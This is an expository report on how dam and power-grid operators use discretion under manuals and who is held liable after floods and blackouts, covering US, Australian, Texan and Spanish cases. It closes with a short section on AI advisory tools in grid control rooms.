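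The inquiry had also asked Seqwater to rewrite the manual. One recommendation, in a database kept by the Bushfire and Natural Hazards CRC, was to consider how much discretion engineers should have and describe when they may use it. Others covered releasing water based on forecasts and whether to keep strategies like W2 and W3. The revision history in Seqwater's *Manual of Operational Procedures for Flood Mitigation* (2021) lists a significant rewrite in November 2014, which drew on an official study of how best to operate the dams. The 2021 edition added explanations for a wider audience but made no substantive change to the procedures. None of the entries from 2014 onwards mentions a change to the engineers' discretion, so it is hard to tell from them how far Seqwater acted on that recommendation.

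### Interpreting a rule during a flood

The engineers at Wivenhoe met the five conditions for effective control far better than the gate operators at Alamo Dam or the dispatchers in Spain. They had forecasts, several days to act, working gates and authority over the releases. Their control was real, so the plaintiffs had good reason to ask how they had used it. They were weakest on information, because they did not know exactly what the manual required, even though they had helped to draft it.

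The manual deliberately let the engineers choose the release rate within each strategy. Apparently by accident, it also left them to choose between two meanings of "predicted" and between two tests for W2. Engineers can discuss, record and defend a choice they know is discretionary, but not one they make without noticing an ambiguity. They may then hand over at the end of a shift to someone who reads the same page differently. An engineer on a night shift might have had an hour to decide what "predicted" meant, and judges who had months to consider it disagreed.

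Removing all discretion would not have solved this, because nobody could have specified the right release for every combination of rain, creek flow and lake level. The drafters could have looked for accidental choices by testing the manual on a few invented floods. If two of them had separately worked through a lake at 68.0 metres with 1.2 metres of rain coming, they might well have found that they disagreed about what "predicted" meant. Testing a lake at 68.6 metres with little water in Lockyer Creek would have exposed the problem with W2.

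Such tests will not find every ambiguity, so engineers also need to record how they interpreted the rule at the time. The inquiry recommended that they record their reasons for key decisions and state the current strategy in every situation report. An entry such as "68.3 metres with releases continuing, so W1" takes a few seconds to write, and the next engineer on duty could question it while there was still time to open the gates.

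## American law on dam operators who follow or depart from the manual

The Queensland courts asked whether the engineers at Wivenhoe had acted carelessly. A court may never reach that question when the United States government runs the dam. People whose property floods can sue the government for negligence under the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, but an immunity for floodwater and an exception for policy judgements block many of these claims. They can also seek compensation under the Constitution by arguing that the government took their property, and for this they do not have to prove that anyone did wrong.

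Whether the operator followed the manual usually makes no difference under the flood immunity, but it can decide the case under the exception for policy judgements. In a takings claim, the government may have to pay whether or not the operator followed it.

### Immunity for floodwater

After a disastrous flood on the Mississippi in 1927, Congress prepared to spend heavily on flood control and did not want to pay for flood damage as well. The Flood Control Act of 1928 provided that "no liability of any kind" would fall on the United States for damage from floodwater. Powell (1986), writing for a majority of the Supreme Court in *United States v. James et al*, held that this immunity covered deaths and injuries as well as property damage. The victims in the case were using reservoirs in Arkansas and Louisiana for recreation when the current swept them through gates that operators had opened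 to control flooding.

This immunity is so broad that the manual is almost irrelevant to a negligence claim. Even if a federal operator plainly violates the manual by opening the gates too late in a storm, the people downstream cannot recover damages for negligence.

The Supreme Court narrowed the immunity in 2001. According to Oyez, an archive of Supreme Court cases, a company called Central Green owned 1,000 acres of pistachio orchards crossed by a federal canal and claimed that careless design, construction and maintenance of the canal had flooded the soil. The lower courts dismissed its claim against the government because the canal belonged to a large water project partly meant for flood control. ELR's *Central Green Co. v. United States* (2001), a legal publisher's summary, explains that the Supreme Court told judges to look instead at the character of the water that did the damage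 and the purposes of its release. The Court sent the case back without deciding whether anyone had to pay.

The government can therefore face a claim if a federal operator carelessly floods an orchard while sending irrigation water to farms in July, but the immunity applies if the operator makes the same mistake while draining a full reservoir after a storm. The Court gave no formula for releases that serve both irrigation and flood control. The immunity also covers only the United States, so a local agency that owns a dam must rely on state law for protection.

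### Policy judgements and mandatory instructions

When the water is not floodwater, the government can still rely on the discretionary function exception, which bars negligence claims over certain choices by federal employees. Marshall (1988), in *Berkovitz et al. v. United States*, set out a two-step test for a unanimous Supreme Court:

1. Did the employee have a choice? The exception does not apply if a statute, regulation or policy specifically prescribed what to do.
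2. Was it the kind of choice that Congress meant to protect, one based on considerations of public policy?

The exception applies only if the answer to both questions is yes. In this case, an infant caught polio from a vaccine, and the family alleged that officials had licensed it without first receiving test data the regulations required. Officials had no discretion to skip that step, so the Court let the claim go ahead.

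*United States v. Gaubert* (1991) made the second step easier for the government to pass. A shareholder had sued over federal regulators' involvement in running a savings bank. According to the U.S. Supreme Court argument transcript, a lower court had held that the exception protected the regulators only until their actions became "operational". The Supreme Court rejected that limit. Day-to-day decisions can qualify if they are open to policy analysis, whether or not the employee actually thought about policy. When a regulation gives employees discretion, the judge presumes that their choices under it rest on policy.

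The Court gave negligent driving as an example of conduct outside the exception. An official driving on government business may make many choices, but they have nothing to do with regulatory policy.

Nadia, a hypothetical federal operator, is sending irrigation water downstream on a dry morning. Farmers want it by noon, so she raises the release from 500 to 2,500 cubic feet per second in one step. The surge wrecks a truck parked at a river crossing, and its owner sues.

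Under a strict manual, the release may rise by at most 250 cubic feet per second in an hour. The increase should have taken eight hours, and Nadia had no discretion to make it faster, so the exception fails at the first step. The truck's owner still has to prove negligence under state law.

Under a flexible manual, operators must raise releases at a suitable rate, weighing farmers' needs against safety downstream. Nadia now has a choice, and it involves the kind of trade-off the exception covers, so the claim probably fails even if she chose badly.

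| What Nadia does | Strict manual | Flexible manual |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses to raise the flow in one step | The claim can go ahead | The exception probably applies |
| Raises it by 250 an hour | The exception applies | The exception probably applies |
| Means to enter 750 but types 2,500 | The claim can go ahead | The claim can probably go ahead |

The second row follows from another part of *Gaubert*. The government is protected when an employee obeys a mandatory instruction, because the employee is carrying out the policy behind it. Under a strict manual, the government's protection therefore depends on whether operators follow it. The typing error in the last row resembles the driver's mistake because neither resulted from weighing considerations.

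Judges can disagree about whether an instruction is specific enough to remove discretion. Advocate's *The Federal Tort Claim Act and the discretionary function exception* describes a 2015 case in which a mountain goat with a history of aggression killed a hiker. The appeals court held that the exception covered the Park Service's choice of non-lethal ways to manage the goat. A dissenting judge pointed to the park's formal policy of protecting visitors from dangerous animals. A dam manual that only tells operators to keep people downstream safe would probably lead to the same dispute. Under Alamo Dam's instructions, gate operators may not make any gate change on their own, which leaves much less room for disagreement.

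### Payment for approved deviations

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. Flooding can count as a taking because the government has in effect used the land to hold or carry water. The government could buy the right to flood someone's land, called a flowage easement, in advance. Owners who sue usually argue that it took this right without paying.

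In *Arkansas Game and Fish Commission v. United States* (2012), the government faced such a claim because the Corps had approved departures from the manual for Clearwater Dam. According to the Supreme Court's opinion, reproduced on FindLaw, the Corps released water more slowly than usual in autumn 1993 to give farmers downstream more time to harvest. It then had to keep releases high well into the following spring and summer, when trees were growing in a state-owned forest 115 miles downstream. The Corps approved similar departures every year until 2000.

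Before the deviations, the river near the forest reached six feet on an average of 64.7 days per growing season. From 1993 to 1999, the average was 91.14 days. The wet soil weakened the oaks' roots, and many trees died when a moderate drought followed. More than 18 million board feet of the state's timber was destroyed or damaged. The state had repeatedly objected to the deviations. The Corps eventually tested their effect on the forest, then stopped them in 2001.

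The trial court awarded the state $5.7 million. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for these claims, reversed the award because the flooding was temporary. The Supreme Court disagreed and told judges to weigh several factors:

- how long the flooding lasted
- whether the government intended or could have foreseen it
- the character of the land and what its owner could reasonably expect
- how severe the damage was

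The government had warned that "every passing flood" from a flood control project might lead to a claim. The Court replied that allowing some claims did not mean all or even many would succeed. In 2013 the Federal Circuit upheld the award.

The Corps had decided on each deviation separately, and a single autumn of slow releases might have done the forest little harm, but the courts considered the deviations together. Approval may protect a manager from blame, but the government still had to pay for the damage. The Federal Circuit reasoned that a reasonable investigation would have revealed the increase in flooding, so an agency cannot avoid paying by failing to investigate.

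### A new manual on the Missouri River

On the Missouri, the Corps changed the manual itself. Justia's *Ideker Farms, Inc. v. United States* (2023) explains that the 1979 edition ranked flood control above recreation and wildlife. The Corps wrote a new edition in 2004 to comply with a court order. This edition no longer ranked the priorities, and the accompanying changes were meant to return the river to a more natural state, according to the Iowa State University Center for Agricultural Law and Taxation's *Federal Circuit Affirms Missouri River Restoration is Per Se Taking of Farmland*.

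In 2014, 372 plaintiffs sued over flooding that they blamed on the changes. The trial court examined 44 test cases and ruled for 28 of the owners on causation, foreseeability and severity. In 2020 it awarded farmers more than $7 million (Wilson, 2023, *Fed. Circ. Finds US Owes Farmers Flooding Loss Damages*).

The Federal Circuit upheld the finding of a taking in 2023. It held that when government action foreseeably causes flooding that will keep recurring, the government has taken a permanent right to flood the land, and judges do not need to weigh the factors from the Arkansas case. The court also set aside the denial of compensation for lost crops and a finding that the government had not caused the 2011 flood. DTN's *Farmers Fight for Fed Flood Payments* (2025) reports that three farms were still seeking payment in February 2025, while the government argued that the appeal had cancelled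 their awards too.

The favourable expert review that GAO obtained after the 2011 flood would have helped rebut a claim of negligence. But in a takings case, the question is whether changes to the river's management caused the flooding, which can happen even when the system is run well.

An agency with an outdated manual has an incentive to keep it, because owners who relied on the old rules may have a claim for compensation if new ones send more water onto their land. The agency may still revise the manual, but it should count any compensation as a cost of doing so.

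### Addicks and Barker after Hurricane Harvey

Houston's Addicks and Barker dams, which date from the 1940s, hold back storm water in reservoirs that are normally dry. The Corps bought only the lower land inside the reservoirs. It had calculated that the interest saved by not buying the rest would exceed the probable damage from larger storms. It also recognised that it would eventually have to flood that land. By the time Hurricane Harvey arrived in August 2017, about 14,000 homes stood inside the reservoirs, according to Insurance Journal (2026), and many of their owners did not know it.

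| Water level (feet above sea level) | Addicks | Barker |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of government-owned land | 103.1 | 95.0 |
| Level at which the manual's special releases could begin | 101.0 | 95.7 |
| Peak during Harvey | 109.1 | 101.6 |

The manual required operators to keep the gates closed as long as necessary to prevent flooding below the dams. Once the reservoirs passed the levels in the second row and kept rising, operators had to release water according to printed schedules. The Corps closed the gates as the storm approached, and the rising water flooded homes upstream. It began the scheduled releases around midnight on 28 August. They peaked two days later at a combined 13,800 cubic feet per second, although the Corps knew that flows above 3,000 could damage property downstream.

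In *Ablan v. United States* (2025), the Federal Circuit upheld the upstream owners' claim that the government had taken a permanent right to flood their land. The court rejected the defence of necessity, which can excuse the government when it must respond to an emergency it could not have foreseen. It also held that the Flood Control Act does not bar takings claims, because Congress cannot override the constitutional duty to pay.

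The downstream owners won in April 2026, when Smith (2026), in *In re Downstream Addicks and Barker (Texas) Flood-Control Reservoirs*, found both a temporary and a permanent taking. Both sides had agreed that the Corps followed the manual, and its staff testified to the same. This would have been a strong defence in a negligence case, but Smith counted the decision to follow the manual, along with the Corps's knowledge of what the schedules would do, as evidence that the Corps had intended the flooding.

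The government argued that such a rare flood was at most a tort, a civil wrong such as negligence, which would have helped its case because the 1928 Act bars tort claims over floodwater. The government also argued that the dams had been in imminent danger. The Corps estimated that their failure would have put 600,000 lives at risk and caused about $21 billion in damage. E&E News' *Army Corps made Texas flooding damage worse, federal judge says* reports that Smith sided with owners who said the dams did not meet the Corps's own definition of "imminent failure". Opening the gates may well still have been the right decision, because operators should not have to wait until a dam is about to fail.

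The parties also disagreed about what to compare the flood with. Suppose a house would have had four feet of water without the dams, three feet with the dams and the releases, and none with the gates closed. The Corps reduced the flood by a foot compared with having no dams, but added three feet compared with keeping the gates closed.

The outcome of a case can depend on what the court compares the flooding with. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (2018) concerns owners whose land flooded when a federal flood protection system failed during Hurricane Katrina. They lost in the Federal Circuit, which considered the government's flood protection work as a whole. LSU Law's *Court Recognizes Reliance Interest in Federal Flood Control Projects* explains that the same court rejected this approach for the Missouri farmers, who had relied on existing protection.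 In Houston, according to ELR's *In re Downstream Addicks and Barker (Texas) Flood-Controlled Reservoirs* (2026), Smith found that the owners suffered more flooding than they would have with the gates closed.

Neither group's case had led to a final payment by mid-2026. Smith's ruling addressed liability but not the amount owed. In the upstream case, the Federal Circuit refused a rehearing in April. The U.S. Solicitor General's *Application for a Further Extension of Time* (2026), dated July, stated that the government had not decided whether to ask the Supreme Court to hear the case. The U.S. Supreme Court's docket for *No. 25A1440* (2026) shows that the Chief Justice gave the government until 4 September to do so.

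### Who paid, and whether operators were liable

| Case | How the Corps used the manual | Compensation | Who owes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearwater Dam | Approved deviations | $5.7 million, upheld in 2013 | United States |
| Missouri River | Changed the manual | More than $7 million awarded in 2020, with payment still in dispute in early 2025 | United States |
| Addicks and Barker, upstream | Followed it and kept the gates closed | $454,535 plus interest for six test properties, partly set aside in 2025 | United States |
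| Addicks and Barker, downstream | Followed it and opened the gates | Not set in the April 2026 ruling | United States |

No individual operator was personally liable in any of these cases. Owners bring takings claims against the United States, so Colonel Lars Zetterstrom, who ordered the Houston releases, was not a defendant. The Westfall Act of 1988 allows people to sue only the government for negligence by federal employees acting within the scope of their jobs. This holds even if the flood immunity or the discretionary function exception then defeats the claim.

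Federal operators therefore have strong protection from damages, which is one part of being free from penalty. These laws do not stop a manager from disciplining operators or passing them over for promotion, and they do not cover people who work for state or local dam owners.

### Strict rules and unpaid victims

One argument against strict manuals is that they make agencies easier to sue, because a lawyer can try to prove that the operator broke a specific instruction. An agency could avoid such claims by replacing "must" with "should consider", but people harmed by a bad choice would then go uncompensated. Operators would also lose the kind of firm limit that could have helped Colonel Caldwell refuse the release at Terminus and Schafer.

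Nadia's case shows that this can happen, but only with some releases. In a flood, the 1928 Act protects the federal government whether its manual is strict or flexible. The difference matters mainly when operators release water for irrigation, hydropower or recreation. Even then, a strict manual protects the government whenever operators follow it. These cases also don't show the Corps loosening a manual to avoid lawsuits. It stopped ranking its priorities on the Missouri because of a court order, and the changes led to years of litigation.

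Compensation without fault answers the second half of the argument, about unpaid victims, by separating payment from blame. The government was liable for approved departures at Clearwater, for a more flexible manual on the Missouri, and for obeying strict instructions in Houston. The owners did not have to show that an operator had made a mistake in any of these cases. Houston's operators could not have avoided liability by choosing differently, because holding water behind the gates flooded one group of owners and releasing it flooded another. The Federal Circuit described the government's role in flooding cases as deciding where the water goes among private citizens. On that view, the public should pay the people whose land it uses to protect everyone else.

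Compensation seems a better way to treat both operators and owners than searching for someone to blame, though it is slow and covers only part of the loss. Nine years after Harvey, the six upstream owners in the test cases were still waiting for final figures. The Federal Circuit disallowed lost rent and the cost of temporary housing, and let the trial court deduct federal disaster aid. The awards averaged about $76,000 a property. At that rate, compensation for 14,000 homes would exceed $1 billion, although six properties are too few for a reliable estimate. The money normally comes from a standing federal fund instead of the Corps's own budget, so even a large award may do little to make the Corps revise a bad manual.

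Compensation without fault also does not reach everyone, because a taking normally has to be the intended or foreseeable result of something the government authorised. If a federal operator misreads a gauge during a storm, opens the wrong gate and floods a house that would otherwise have stayed dry, the 1928 Act bars the owner's negligence claim. The takings claim will probably fail too, because nobody planned the mistake or could have foreseen it. That owner may be less likely to be compensated than anyone else in this section, even though the operator's fault is clearest in this case.

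## Who was held liable after blackouts

Customers who lose money in a blackout seldom have a better chance of compensation than an owner whose house floods because a federal operator misread a gauge. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force cites estimates that the 2003 blackout cost the United States between $4 billion and $10 billion, yet an Ohio court dismissed a class action on behalf of everyone who had lost power. Companies paid large sums after some blackouts, but mostly to shareholders, government bodies and firms with electricity to sell.

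### Why customers seldom recover their losses

Power companies sell electricity under a tariff, a schedule of prices and terms that a regulator approves. Many tariffs limit what the company owes after an outage. In *Houston Lighting & Power Co. v. Auchan USA, Inc.* (1999), the Supreme Court of Texas held that one such clause limited what a customer could recover for a utility's negligence to repairs and physical damage. Under that clause, for example, a restaurant could claim for a ruined freezer but not for lost sales.

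Courts accept these limits on utilities' liability because they help keep prices down. In *Lee v. Consolidated Edison Co. of New York* (vLex), a New York court called them an inherent part of setting rates. A customer in New York has to prove gross negligence, meaning the company failed to take even slight care. In a Massachusetts case on Midpage, a judge ruled that an approved tariff can limit a utility's liability even for gross negligence, which an ordinary private contract cannot do. Grid companies have similar terms. IESO's *Liability Frameworks of North American System Operators* (2021) reproduces a clause in which the Midwest grid company broadly excludes liability to customers and third parties.

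A customer may also have trouble finding anyone who can award damages. In *Ippolito v. First Energy Corp* (2004), a class action over the 2003 blackout, the Court of Appeals of Ohio held that complaints about electricity service must go to the state utility commission first, even if they allege gross negligence. In an earlier Ohio case, a trial judge had objected that the commission could not award damages, but the state's highest court still stopped that judge from hearing the claim. In *Gary Peterson v. PECO Energy Company*, a man complained to the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission that an outage had damaged his electronics. The commission's judge denied the complaint because the commission had no power to award damages and the tariff limited the company's liability.

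Public bodies can be immune from liability, but not automatically. New York's highest court let homeowners proceed with claims that the Long Island Power Authority should have shut off power before Hurricane Sandy arrived. According to the New York Appellate Digest's *Complaints Against Long Island Electric Power Providers Stated Causes of Action*, the authority had not shown at that early stage that it was immune.

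New York's 1977 blackout is a rare case in which customers won. After lightning struck Con Edison's transmission lines, the company's system operator failed to follow instructions to shed load. A jury found the company grossly negligent, and under the New York Court of Appeals' decision in *Food Pageant, Inc. v. Consolidated Edison Co., Inc* (1981), it had to pay a grocery business for spoiled food. LexPlug's case summary, *Food Pageant, Inc. v. Consolidated Edison Co*, explains that the jury needed no expert on what a careful company would have done, because anyone can understand a failure to follow direct instructions in an emergency.

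Even that finding of gross negligence did not make Con Edison liable to everyone injured during the blackout. One tenant fell on defective stairs in a part of the building where the landlord was Con Edison's customer. The state's highest court rejected the tenant's claim against the company in order to limit liability, according to a later decision on FindLaw.

Limits on liability may leave a company with too little reason to prevent blackouts. If it considers only its own costs, it will pay for prevention when

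cost of prevention < *p* × *L*

where *p* is the chance of a blackout and *L* is what the company would have to pay afterwards. Suppose a $50 million upgrade would remove a 20 per cent chance of a blackout that would cost customers $400 million. The upgrade is worth making, because the expected loss is $80 million. But if the company would pay only a $20 million fine, its expected cost is $4 million and it saves money by doing nothing.

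Regulators can correct this by letting the company charge customers for the upgrade, as the Task Force recommended for sensible spending on reliability. Paying for prevention this way is probably better than years of litigation, provided the regulator can tell which upgrades are worth having.

### Protecting operators who shed load

In 2004 the Task Force recommended that lawmakers and regulators protect operators, both companies and individuals, from lawsuits for shedding load under approved guidelines. It also recommended that these officials publicly declare that such cuts were not a sign of operator failure. The Task Force worried that operators might otherwise hesitate to shed load for fear of lawsuits or retaliation.

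Customers had sued over deliberate cuts before. *Liability of Public Utility for Temporary Interruption of Service* describes a Missouri food chain whose stock spoiled when a utility cut power to selected areas during a record heatwave. A jury found for the chain, but the trial judge set the verdict aside and the case went to appeal.

An operator also has trouble proving that a cut was necessary. Suppose the operator can cut 1,500 MW now or accept a 10 per cent chance of losing 61,800 MW, the demand in the area that the 2003 blackout affected. The expected loss from waiting is 6,180 MW, about four times the cut. But nine times out of ten the grid would have survived without the cut, and the customers who lost power will know only that someone disconnected them.

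The recommendation led to little new law. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the Implementation of the Task Force Recommendations* (2006) says that some American state regulators had informally called existing protection adequate, and that Canadian authorities reported the same of their own laws and tariffs. FERC offered to consider liability limits in tariffs case by case. NERC had adopted standards for when operators should shed load, and the Task Force presumed that operators who followed these standards had enough protection.

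The Task Force concluded that no further action was needed, but said NERC should address the matter in a standard if the protection was meant for all operators. It called retaliation a "powerful disincentive". Mondaq reports that a presidential advisory council still found no protection from liability in the Federal Power Act for grid owners and operators during emergencies.

As with federal dam operators, even a complete ban on lawsuits would not have stopped managers from punishing a dispatcher in other ways.

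### From voluntary standards to fines

The Task Force's first recommendation, mandatory reliability standards with penalties, had much more effect. A 2005 law provided for these standards, and under it NERC became the official US standards body in 2006, with FERC overseeing it.

That was too late to fine FirstEnergy under the new system. But Associated Press (2004) reported that the company settled shareholders' lawsuits for $89.9 million without admitting wrongdoing. The suits also concerned a long shutdown at a nuclear plant and a correction to the company's accounts, so only part of the sum related to the blackout. Insurers paid $71.9 million, or 80 per cent.

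The blackout of 8 September 2011 in Arizona and southern California showed what the new powers could do. About 5 million people lost power for several hours. FERC opened proceedings against six organisations, all of which settled. Energy Policy Update (2015) gives these penalties for five of them:

| Organisation | What it is | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona Public Service | Power company | $3.25 million |
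| Imperial Irrigation District | Customer-owned utility | $12 million |
| Southern California Edison | Power company | $650,000 |
| California ISO | Grid company | $6 million |
| Western Area Power Administration | Federal agency | None |

These settlements total $21.9 million, or about $8 for each of the 2.7 million customers who lost power, but none of the money was compensation for those customers. The sixth organisation, the Western Electricity Coordinating Council, which oversaw reliability in the region, settled in May 2015.

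Much of the money stayed with the utilities that had agreed to pay it. According to the National Law Review, Arizona Public Service paid $2 million to the US Treasury and NERC and had to spend the other $1.25 million on reliability. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Utility to pay $12M for 2011 blackout* (2014) reports that the Imperial Irrigation District paid $3 million to the Treasury and agreed to invest $9 million in its grid. Requiring these improvements makes sense, since a fine paid entirely to the Treasury would not have strengthened the grid. But the district belongs to its customers, so the people who lost power probably also bore the cost of the penalty.

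A botched maintenance procedure started the blackout, but the regulators' findings against Arizona Public Service were about its planning. The regulators concluded that the company had not done a study specific to that day or coordinated its studies with its neighbours. The company neither admitted nor denied the violations.

### A human override of the Texas price formula

During the Texas emergency of February 2021, regulators overrode a pricing algorithm. Texas pays power plants only for the electricity they produce and relies on high prices during shortages to attract more supply. ERCOT, the grid operator, uses a formula that raises the price as spare capacity falls. In 2021 the price was capped at $9,000 per MWh, which was also the official estimate of what a customer would pay to avoid losing power.

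On 15 February ERCOT was ordering blackouts, so the price should have been near $9,000, but at times it fell to about $1,200. ERCOT was holding some capacity in reserve to keep the grid stable, and believed the formula was counting those reserves as a sign that the blackouts had ended.

ERCOT notified the Public Utility Commission, the state regulator. The commission met that evening and ordered ERCOT to make prices reflect the blackouts, which ERCOT did by entering a value into the formula by hand. The commission also ordered ERCOT to correct earlier prices, but withdrew that instruction the next day. The manual value stayed in place until the grid returned to normal on 19 February.

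Changing one input to the formula was enough to set the price. A company buying 1,000 MW would pay $1.2 million an hour at $1,200 per MWh and $9 million at $9,000. Over three days the difference would be about $562 million, which is an upper estimate because $1,200 was the low point. Luminant, which both sells and buys power, said it lost a net $1 billion on purchases at the higher price.

Luminant challenged the orders, and in March 2023 an appeals court held that the commission had no authority to set prices in this way. An expert quoted in The Texas Tribune (2023) said that reversing the payments could create a "gigantic mess". In June 2024 the Supreme Court of Texas upheld the orders in *Public Utility Commission of Texas v. Luminant Energy Company LLC* (2024). E&E News' *Court finds Texas was right to max out electricity prices* reports that the vote was 7–0.

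The case turned on two questions:

- Authority: state law favours competitive prices only "to the greatest extent feasible", and gives the commission complete authority over ERCOT to keep the grid reliable. The judges held that competition may sometimes have to give way.
- Procedure: the commission never filed the orders for publication in the state register. Publication would have taken almost two weeks, by which time the orders would have expired. The judges accepted notices on the commission's and ERCOT's websites, and an email to market participants, as close enough to the required procedure.

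The court refused to decide whether the override had been necessary, or whether higher prices or the blackouts themselves had saved the grid, and left those questions to the commission's expertise. The ruling therefore shows that the override was lawful, but not that it worked. Large factories might use less electricity when prices were high, but almost half of the state's generating equipment had frozen and gone offline, and its owners could not thaw it just because prices had risen.

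The commission had good reason to step in, since a price of $1,200 during blackouts contradicted the formula's purpose. Its decision about when to stop is harder to defend. According to the Federalist Society, the San Antonio utility CPS Energy argued that ERCOT kept the price high long after the emergency had ended, costing buyers $16 billion. The order referred to customers' demand "being shed", but a value entered by hand stays in place after the last customer is reconnected until someone changes it. ERCOT could have tied the value to the load still being shed, or the commission could have made it expire at a set time unless someone renewed it.

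Texas later provided for such interventions in law. Since September 2023 the commission has been able to give ERCOT spoken instructions in an emergency, but it must set criteria for what counts as one. The commission has also lowered the price cap to $5,000.

### Texas claims over deaths, injuries and damage

Thousands of people also sued over the outages themselves. They named almost every kind of company involved in supplying their electricity, and each kind had a different defence.

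| Defendant | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| ERCOT | Immune, 2023 | It performs a government function |
| Power plant owners | Claims dismissed; the highest court left this in place in March 2026 | They owed homes and businesses no duty to supply them directly |
| Power-line companies | Ordinary negligence claims dismissed, 2024 | The tariff barred them, and the companies owed no such duty over emergency load shedding |
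| Power-line companies | Gross negligence and nuisance claims dismissed, 2025 | The claims were legally flawed, but the plaintiffs could amend them |

The Texas Tribune's *ERCOT can't be sued over power grid failures during 2021 winter storm* (2023) reports that judges voted five to four to give ERCOT immunity. ERCOT is a private non-profit corporation, and the dissenting judges said the court had never before given immunity to a purely private body. The majority replied, in a passage quoted by JD Supra, that "ERCOT is accountable to the state" and that the legislature was addressing its failures. That accountability can change the grid, but it does not compensate people for burst pipes or funeral costs. The majority still left room for constitutional claims like those CPS had brought.

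The power-line companies were in almost exactly the position that the 2004 recommendation had described. They had cut off customers on ERCOT's orders, and customers sued them. A business group, the Texas Civil Justice League, said they were the only defendants left in a $10 billion lawsuit. In June 2025, more than four years after the storm, the Texas Supreme Court unanimously rejected the remaining claims in their existing form. But Curriden reports in *Winter Storm Uri Lawsuits Seeking Billions of Dollars Narrowed But Still Alive* (2025) that the judges also told the plaintiffs how they could try again.

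That distinction seems reasonable. Obeying an order to cut power saved the grid, so a company should not have to pay for the cut itself. How it chose whom to cut off, and for how long, is a separate question. A customer left without heat for four days has a stronger complaint than one who lost power for an hour in a rotating outage.

The March 2026 order ended the claims against power plant owners. Gibson Dunn (2026), a law firm that represented one of the owners, counted more than 200 cases and 20,000 plaintiffs. *Texas court tosses winter storm cases against power companies* (Lee and Webb, 2026) describes the order as the end of a major effort to hold the state's electricity industry responsible. The order did not decide whether customers could succeed with amended claims against the power-line companies.

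Dividing the power industry among several companies can leave customers with nobody to sue. The plant owners' defence was that they sold power into a market, not to households. The companies that delivered it to households were protected by a tariff, and the company that coordinated them had immunity. Each rule has a sensible purpose, but together they left a family without heat to bear its own losses, even though official investigators had shown in detail what went wrong.

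### Spain's regulator and the dispute over voltage

After the Iberian blackout of April 2025, Spain's markets and competition commission started proceedings against both sides of the main dispute. It announced its first cases on 17 April 2026 (CNMC, 2026). Ara's *Competition points to Red Eléctrica for its role during the blackout* (2026) reports that one concerned the grid company and 19 concerned power plants.

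The CNMC opened 15 more cases a week later. Diari Catalunya's *CNMC expands blackout investigation with 15 new sanctioning proceedings* reports that the regulator classed the case against Red Eléctrica as "very serious" because the company may have failed in its basic duty to keep the system running safely. On 27 April the regulator opened another very serious case against the power company Iberdrola over its management of nuclear output. Renovables Verdes' *The CNMC increases the number of sanctioning proceedings for the electricity blackout* later put the total at about a hundred cases, with possible fines of up to €60 million or a percentage of annual turnover.

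These cases are allegations. The regulator has said that opening one does not mean the company caused the blackout, and a plant could have broken a rule for months without affecting what happened on 28 April.

Red Eléctrica blames plants that did not control voltage as they should have. The generators' side points to what Red Eléctrica already knew. At a parliamentary inquiry, recorded by the Congreso de los Diputados, a speaker said that Iberdrola and other companies had warned Red Eléctrica about swings and abnormal voltages in the days before the blackout and that morning. Recordings of control room conversations had also become public. In May 2026 another speaker doubted that disconnected recordings would add much to the European experts' report. The generators' association gave its account to the inquiry in June.

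Both sides could be right. If the warnings were clear, Red Eléctrica had information it could have used to prepare. If plants were absorbing less reactive power than they should have, its operators had less control over voltage than they were entitled to expect. A regulator can fine each company for its own breach without deciding what share of the blackout it caused. A customer seeking damages may have to prove the causal link between a breach and the blackout, which is much harder when the experts have found no single cause.

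### Who took the blame and who paid

| Blackout | Main criticism in official findings | Who paid, or may have to |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio, 2003 | FirstEnergy's alarms, training and tree-trimming, and weak regional coordination | FirstEnergy and its insurers, to shareholders |
| US Southwest, 2011 | Poor planning and coordination | Utilities and grid organisations, through penalties and required upgrades |
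| Texas, 2021 | Frozen plants and failures in the gas supply | Buyers of power at $9,000; customers bore their own losses |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | Many causes, including weak voltage control | Red Eléctrica and power plant owners, if the CNMC fines them |

Elish's claim that the nearest human absorbs the blame fits this record poorly. In 2011 the regulators looked beyond the maintenance error to the companies' planning. In Texas, all three members of the Public Utility Commission, who were among the most senior people involved, resigned after the storm. None of the penalties or settlements described here required a dispatcher to pay.

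The 1977 New York blackout comes closest to supporting Elish, because the case against Con Edison relied on what its system operator had failed to do. But blaming the operator helped the grocery business win its suit rather than protecting the company, because an employer is generally liable for its employees' negligence at work. Where that rule applies, a company's lawyers have good reason to argue that the operator acted properly.

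Elish was writing about public perceptions, however, which lawsuits and fines reflect imperfectly. They also don't show whether a company dismissed a dispatcher, took away their certificate or quietly stopped offering them promotion. The Task Force thought retaliation likely enough to warn about it twice. An investigator could find out how common it is by asking where the people on duty during each major blackout are working a year or two later.

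## What AI law and practice ask of human overseers

Courts and regulators examined operators' control after floods and blackouts, whereas the European Union's AI Act requires companies to provide for human control when they design and introduce certain AI systems. Dispatch software such as SCED optimises without learning from data, but grid companies have begun to add systems that do learn from it.

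### AI in grid control rooms

Most of the documented systems advise people or handle paperwork. TenneT, a grid company in the Netherlands and Germany, has put a tool called GridOptions into its control room. It gives dispatchers context and recommendations, and the dispatchers decide what to do.

The California ISO began a pilot in 2025 that uses large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, to help staff manage requests to take equipment out of service for maintenance. Latitude Media reports that the supplier, OATI, trained the models on past outages, internal dictionaries and operating procedures, after several months of listening sessions with more than 200 grid operators. The tool makes no predictions, but it could still affect dispatch if it recorded the wrong line as out of service, because SCED would then calculate flows for a network that didn't match the real one.

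Other systems are still being researched. Kroposki (2025), in *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, describes floods of 1,000 alarms an hour, more than a dispatcher can read and think about. Kroposki's employer, the National Laboratory of the Rockies in the United States, is developing eGridGPT, an assistant for dispatchers. Choi (2026), in *Control Room of the Future*, presents an alarm tool that runs on local computers and comes from the same project.

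Such a tool could make important alarms easier to find. It could also recreate FirstEnergy's problem in 2003, when operators took the absence of alarms to mean that all was well. If the tool leaves out an important alarm, nothing on the screen gives the dispatcher a reason to look further.

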